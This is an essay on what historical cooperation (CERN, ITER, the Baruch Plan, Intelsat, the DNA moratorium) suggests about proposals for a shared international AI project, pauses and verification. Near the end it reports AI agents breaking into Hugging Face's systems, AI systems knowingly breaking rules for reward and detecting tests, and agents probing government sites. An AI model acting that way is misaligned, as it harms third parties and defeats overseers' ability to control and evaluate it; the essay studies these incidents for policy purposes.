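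The American Academy studied both successful and unsuccessful scientific partnerships, an improvement on studying only famous successes. It recommends choosing projects for their scientific merit, agreeing on scope and management early, honouring financial commitments, and writing a shared code of conduct. It also concluded that American funding agencies manage most such projects successfully. That may well be true, but the Academy relied in part on workshops and consultations with government funding agencies, which were not neutral sources on their own performance.

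The result of a before-and-after comparison can also depend on when the comparison ends, as ITER shows. The Academy blamed the project's early troubles on poor management and on putting diplomacy ahead of science, and in 2021 it wrote that reforms begun in late 2014 had delivered what was promised. The next year ITER disclosed faults in its reactor chamber, and in 2024 it announced further long delays.

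### Too few cases and too many causes

Even if each of the nine features in the table had only two possible values, there would be 512 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Historians can't rerun events with one feature changed, and many of the features tend to occur together.

Suppose one historian credits CERN's success to its voting rules, which gave small states a voice while protecting large ones from paying for programmes they didn't want. Another credits the low military value of particle physics. Both would have expected CERN to last, so they cannot settle their disagreement by pointing to its survival. They would need to look at a shared laboratory with similar rules that did military work, and at another with bad rules that did no military work.

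ITER comes closest to the second of these. It has little military value, and its members must agree unanimously on several important matters. Its survival slightly favours the historian who credits low military value. CERN's survival under two different rules for approving budgets is another clue, but the old rule might have driven some governments out if CERN had kept it. Also, no case in the table combines CERN's rules with military research.

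Comparing only well-known successes can also mislead. Suppose forty groups of countries each set up a joint laboratory in which every member has an equal vote, and only four of the laboratories last. A historian who studied only those four might recommend equal votes, though the thirty-six that failed had them too. CERN and Asilomar became famous partly because they were thought successful, while few people remember the attempt by CERN and Euratom to cooperate on fusion. Vermeer studies examples that people already cite, which makes sense for policy but keeps whatever bias made those examples famous.

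Famous failures can also mislead. The Baruch Plan attracts historians because it was ambitious and failed visibly, but a study of modest agreements might make cooperation between rivals look less hopeless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds several warnings about such limits. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, recommend learning less from how a single episode ended than from the many moments when officials received information, changed their minds or made plans.

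Founders also choose what to share, and often pick work they expect to be easy, as CERN's did when they left out a reactor. The laboratory's long life is therefore weak evidence of how the same rules would work on something governments were desperate to win. Shared projects with low stakes will tend to last longer, and people will credit the rules with some of what the low stakes achieved.

Inspection has the opposite problem, because governments tend to ask for it where they expect cheating. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements by their purpose, powers, governance and record of violations. They conclude that verification is essential, largely because inspections have been vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet programme went undetected under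 it. But there were serious violations of the agreements with inspectors too. Iran ran a secret nuclear programme, and Syria used chemical weapons.

The number of violations is a poor measure of whether inspectors do any good, just as the number of sick people in a hospital is a poor measure of the hospital. A better test is what happened once somebody became suspicious. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, which led to sanctions and, in 2015, to a deal that limited the programme. Western governments that suspected Soviet violations in the 1980s had no inspectors to establish the facts.

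### The closest pairs

Comparison is most informative when the cases are alike in most respects. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both ban weapons made with materials and equipment that also have civilian uses, but only the chemical one provides for inspections. The chemical convention also came into force in 1997, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, so if states have complied with it better, the reason may be the inspections or the end of the Cold War.

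The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 involved the same technology and the same two rivals. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance. The later treaty became possible when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the cooperation that followed as a "tacit partnership".

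The 1946 and 1968 cases support the idea that symmetry between the superpowers helps, but the terms also differed. In 1946 the United States proposed that both it and the Soviet Union hand their atomic plants to an international owner. In 1968 both countries kept their weapons and asked other states to do without them. The 1968 agreement might have been easier for the superpowers to accept even if one had still been far ahead.

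The failed attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 and the successful one in 1940 are more closely matched. They involved many of the same physicists and very similar plans, little more than a year apart. War had broken out in between, but the later plan also had stronger backing, so the war may not fully explain its success. The pair is still good evidence that scientists who refuse restraint in peacetime may accept it when an enemy is close.

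The recombinant DNA moratorium and the San Francisco breach of 1977 are also closely comparable, since they involved the same field and some of the same laboratories. By 1977 the rules were more formal and had a funder's backing, which should have improved compliance. But the researchers were also racing for something with obvious commercial value. This suggests that a larger reward can outweigh better enforcement, though the evidence is a single breach that may have begun as a misunderstanding.

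Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested CERN and ITER at the same time, and many of the same European governments had a say in both. CERN broke with Russia and ITER did not, but Russia was a full member only of ITER, which also needed Russian parts. Either difference could explain why the two organizations acted differently.

CERN's treatment of Dubna helps separate the two explanations. Unlike ITER, which depended on Russian parts, CERN did not depend on Dubna for its main machine, but it kept its agreement with the institute anyway. The institute's legal status and CERN's voting rule seem to explain why. Legal arrangements can therefore preserve some cooperation even where members could manage without each other.

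Williams's study of the genome comes closest to an experiment, because she could compare hundreds of similar genes that became public a year apart. Treaties don't allow this kind of comparison, because governments sign few of them and never choose the terms at random.

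## How the precedents are used in arguments about AI

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on treaties, so people who want a shared AI project have to argue from the few cases there are. Their argument usually depends on five claims:

- Rivals are racing to build advanced AI, or soon will be, and the race endangers everyone.
- The leaders would gain more by pooling their work than by trying to win.
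- Members could detect cheating early enough to respond.
- The project could protect its results from thieves.
- Earlier projects show that governments can cooperate in this way.

A weakness in any one of these could cause the project to fail. For example, a project that could not protect its results would gather its members' best work in one place, where a rival could steal it.

### Danger, detection and theft

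Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be dangerous because developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster if they neglect safety. A race would also leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Such uncertainty justifies some precautions, but a government could accept it and still think that giving up its national programme was too great a sacrifice.

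It is also unclear whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to build it first. They find less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export limits on advanced chips. If there is no race yet, a project among American allies might provoke China into starting the race that the project was supposed to prevent.

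Detecting a secret AI programme would be hard because inspectors can't count AI systems as they count missiles, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Supporters of a shared project therefore want to count chips. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) points out that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and that cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. The paper quotes an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations worldwide could assemble enough chips to train a leading model.

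Counting chips is a promising way to detect cheating for some years but a poor basis for a permanent treaty, because as algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the legal limit on training over time. But inspectors would then have to watch more and smaller computers, most of them doing something harmless, and would see more of their owners' secrets.

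Theft may be the hardest problem. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, set out a plan for a "CERN for AI" in December 2024. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he admits that today's AI is "far from secure", since the biggest data centres are poorly protected and the secure ones are small. The most valuable product is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a thief could copy them. Klaus Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union how to make a plutonium bomb, but it still had to get the plutonium elsewhere. A spy who copied the weights would have the finished model, though his government would still need chips to run it.

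Brundage therefore proposes that members build secure chips and data centres before combining their work on more capable AI. He also suggests trying to divide the project's technical secrets among separate teams, so that one spy could reveal only some of them. He concedes that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

### The case for racing

Some people think the leader would gain more by winning, and that winning would also be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He reasoned that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, while one with a rival close behind could not risk slowing down. He thought the United States could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.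 He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, so he thought it mattered a great deal who built it first. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, regards the rivalry as fierce and likely to continue, and believes "the United States can compete—and win".

Aschenbrenner's argument about a lead has some support in the race models, where a competitor who is far ahead can be more careful. The history gives less support to his argument about negotiating from strength. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union still refused the American terms.

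Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes too much about both countries. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose power without the Americans suffering more than they could bear. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

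These objections differ in strength. Rendall and colleagues themselves give good reasons to doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over research that looked harmless. The objection about the Trump administration depends on who holds office at the time. Aschenbrenner will find it harder to explain why any government would use its lead to slow down, because a leader who believes that winning matters above all will always have a reason to wait a little longer.

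Supporters of racing can still say that a country that holds back has no remedy if its rival does not. Rendall and colleagues suggest a kind of cooperation that would work despite this problem. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so even a state that is trying to win has reason to share methods that would prevent that. Such sharing is more likely to happen than a shared project because governments would have to do much less. It would make each competitor somewhat safer but would not stop them from hurrying.

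### Three projects called a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. In *CERN for AI*, a proposal from a European think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues mainly want Europe to catch up. The table compares their design with Brundage's and with MAGIC, the body that Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

| | Juijn and colleagues | Brundage | Hausenloy and colleagues |
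|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A competitive European AI industry and trustworthy AI | The most capable AI, developed safely and for everyone | Preventing a catastrophe |
| Members | European Union countries, with like-minded partners | A few companies and countries at first, including the United States, and eventually all countries | All willing states, perhaps led by the United States and China |
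| Advanced AI work elsewhere | Continues | Continues at first, but falls behind the project | Illegal above a set amount of computing |
| Use of results | Companies build on the project's basic research | Weaker versions of the AI spread around the world | Members share the benefits, but the research stays secret |

Juijn and colleagues propose spending €30–35 billion over three years, mostly because no single European government or company could pay for competitive computing. They counted about 32,000 AI chips in Europe's shared public supercomputers when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Their design is the closest to the real CERN, whose founders also pooled their money because none of them could match an American machine alone. But it would add a competitor to the race. Its research on trustworthy AI could still benefit everybody if its managers continued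 that work even when Europe seemed to be losing.

Brundage wants the competitors to merge gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. He would also use conditional promises, which bind nobody until enough companies have signed. This approach is a good answer to the staging problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Unlike the two sides in 1946, the leading AI developers all hold the same kind of asset, computing power, and can measure it. But companies that have pooled 1% of their computing power can still race with the other 99%.

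Brundage acknowledges that his plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did. He finds some hope in AI having begun in private companies rather than a military programme. He also points out that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of a machine essential to making the best chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. He is least sure about military uses. His definition of the project excludes them, but he wonders whether it should include defensive work. Including it would give up the exclusion of military work, the feature that most helped countries agree on CERN.

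MAGIC resembles the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 more than it resembles CERN. Hausenloy and colleagues would make it the only institution in the world allowed to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10<sup>25</sup> according to Juijn and colleagues, so the limit would have banned training a model that was already on sale. If MAGIC's scientists could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The plan would prevent a race if every capable state obeyed, but Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

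A government that says it supports a CERN for AI could therefore want to compete with today's leading AI developers, merge with them or outlaw them. CERN's record offers some evidence about competing with them, a little about merging with them and none about outlawing them.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, doubts that governments could copy CERN. Its founding countries were few and close to one another, agreed about its purpose, and kept out military and commercial work. Several of them scaled back their national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva, with no guarantee of contracts in return. Governments don't treat AI this way. South Korea, for example, wants to be one of the world's three leading AI powers by 2027, and France has promised money for national champions.

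Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists meet periodically to review existing research and agree on what it shows. Such a body would cost little and suit a field whose experts are spread around the world. It might also correct exaggerated beliefs about a rival's progress, like those that drove the missile race of the 1950s. But it would depend on what companies chose to reveal, and its reports would not oblige anyone to slow down.

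### An Intelsat for AGI

CERN's work had no obvious commercial value, whereas AGI would have a great deal. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar therefore chose Intelsat as their precedent in the 2025 study cited earlier. They call Intelsat proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology, and argue that the leading country can gain more by sharing such a technology than by acting alone.

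Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. MacAskill and Hadshar think one difference favours their idea, because the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. But the study also mentions that armed forces set up satellite systems separate from Intelsat. The members could share the civilian network partly because they did not have to share the military ones. Civilian and military uses may be harder to separate with AGI, since the same model might be able to design drugs and plan cyberattacks.

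MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

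The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together get 15%. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10%, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would require a two-thirds majority, so if every share carried a vote, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points. This is slightly more than the 12.5 points that Intelsat required in 1964, and almost exactly the other founders' combined share.

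But not every share would carry a vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to decide everything alone. In his main text, MacAskill prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need at least five of the others. The draft treaty in his appendix omits that condition, and the allies' influence could depend on whether a negotiated treaty included it.

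The project would also limit members' AI work at home, whereas members of CERN and Intelsat never had to limit their weapons programmes. A member would need permission to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and would have to accept oversight to check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit and did not attack members would receive profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that disobeyed would lose all trade related to AI.

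MacAskill worries that the strongest member might defect. Under his plan, half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down with switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These precautions are sensible given that the United States left its wartime pool with Britain in 1946 and kept all the large plants. They would work only if American officials could not disable the switches, or copy the weights while the project was using them.

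The design would speed up AI at first. MacAskill accepts this because he wants the project to be far enough ahead that it could pause without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner gives a similar reason for racing, but in MacAskill's design a group of allies would hold the lead. Both approaches also risk racing or conflict with China. China would not be a founder of MacAskill's project, and Forethought says this risk would be greater than with a project led by the United Nations. In its first years, an Intelsat for AGI would therefore resemble the wartime bomb project more than Intelsat, because allies would be pooling their work to stay ahead of an outsider.

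MacAskill presents this as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He suggests that allies could press the United States to join by threatening to withhold chip-making machines. He admits such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed AGI was close.

### Selling shares in AI companies

Advocates of "open global investment" think governments could achieve much of this without a new organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The companies' home government would regulate them but promise not to seize them. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some votes, which might give a rival state less reason to race.

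Wide shareholding has the advantage of relying on property law, which already exists and which investors trust, while an international AGI project would have to invent its rules in a hurry. Advocates also argue that it would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's population. This is partly true, but people with no savings would own nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

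This arrangement pools money rather than research. If several companies took part, they would still compete, and each could cut its safety work to get ahead. If only one did, the arrangement would depend on its home government keeping a promise when it had the most to gain by breaking it. Advocates accept that China might run its own programme even if it owned a large share of an American company.

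### Publishing and pausing

Some people want AI developers to publish their models, as the genome project published its data. This would make it harder for one company to own the technology. Brundage would release weaker models openly in the last stage of his plan, but he warns that nobody can undo such a release. An attacker could also do more with a model than with the sequence of a human gene.

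Safety research can also make AI more powerful, which complicates the compromise Rendall and colleagues recommend of publishing only the methods that make AI safer. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same abilities from a smaller model, so that a system relies less on workings nobody understands. Applied to the largest models, the same technique could make them far more capable. Somebody would therefore have to check each result before releasing it, which the genome project's leaders were able to avoid.

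People who want to pause AI development often look to the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, called for a pause in giant AI experiments in an open letter. The moratorium shows that researchers can stop valuable work without inspectors if they fear the consequences. But the biologists wanted credit, so anyone who cheated would have had to reveal the cheating by publishing. An AI company can train a model in secret and make money from it without explaining how. In this respect it is more like the laboratories that raced to make insulin, one of which broke the rules.

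The number of competitors also matters. Few laboratories could do the forbidden experiments in 1974. According to Rendall and colleagues, a 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes could not have afforded to train a leading model. A pause among the few that can afford it might hold for a while, but it would become less useful each year as the cost of catching up fell.

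### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Zaidi and Dafoe warned in 2021 that the early history of atomic energy is in several ways a poor guide to AI. The table shows some of the differences they listed and how each looked by October 2026.

| | Zaidi and Dafoe in 2021 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | States controlled early nuclear work, while companies lead in AI | Still true |
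| Secrecy | States guarded nuclear technology closely, while AI is more public | Less true, since leading companies keep many of their methods secret |
| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima showed what a bomb could do, while AI accidents can seem fantastic | Less true, after AI systems attacked a real company |
| Safety | AI accidents are probably harder to prevent | Still true, and some systems can tell when people are testing them |
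| Verification | Outsiders can see nuclear tests and missiles more easily | Still true, though inspectors could count chips |
| Value of getting further ahead | More bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious limit | Still unclear |
| Relations between the great powers | Less hostile than in the 1940s | Less true, with American officials talking of a race with China |

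The evidence of danger has changed most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's findings as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. After this incident, officials can hardly dismiss the risk as science fiction. But the attack did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima, and even that did not bring about international control of nuclear weapons.

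Companies could help or hinder an AI agreement. In 1946 two governments could have settled the matter between them, because nobody else in either country was building bombs. An AI treaty would also need laws that bound private companies, and many of them would lobby against it. But companies can also restrain themselves without waiting for a treaty.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the value of a bigger lead. The superpowers limited their strategic weapons in 1972, when building more would have gained them little. If every improvement in AI keeps bringing an advantage, equal strength might not lead to the same restraint. Some analysts fear that AI could let a country find and destroy its enemy's nuclear submarines. Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this.

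### What companies and governments did in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working towards global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

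Embedded evaluators are a means of verification, introduced before there is any agreement to verify, rather than a pooled project or a pause. That may be the right order, since rivals would find a later pause easier to trust if evaluators they believed were already working inside the companies. But evaluators at two companies cannot verify what a third is doing. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is a competitor, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

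Companies also paused some of their own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again after further incidents. The company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

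These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, but none was a moratorium in the sense used here, because no rival had agreed to stop. They resemble Paul Berg's decision to cancel his own experiment in 1971 more than the appeal he helped write three years later. A company that pauses alone can also resume without breaking a promise to anyone.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not require the companies to pool research or pause any experiment. Its first serious test will come when an auditor objects to a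 product that a company badly wants to sell.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These talks don't pool research or pause it either, and the United Nations commission of 1946 failed even though both rivals had agreed to it. But this is the only one of these steps that includes the two governments most likely to race. The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue produces nothing, because a government whose AI system accidentally attacks a foreign network will need a quick way to explain that it did not order the attack.
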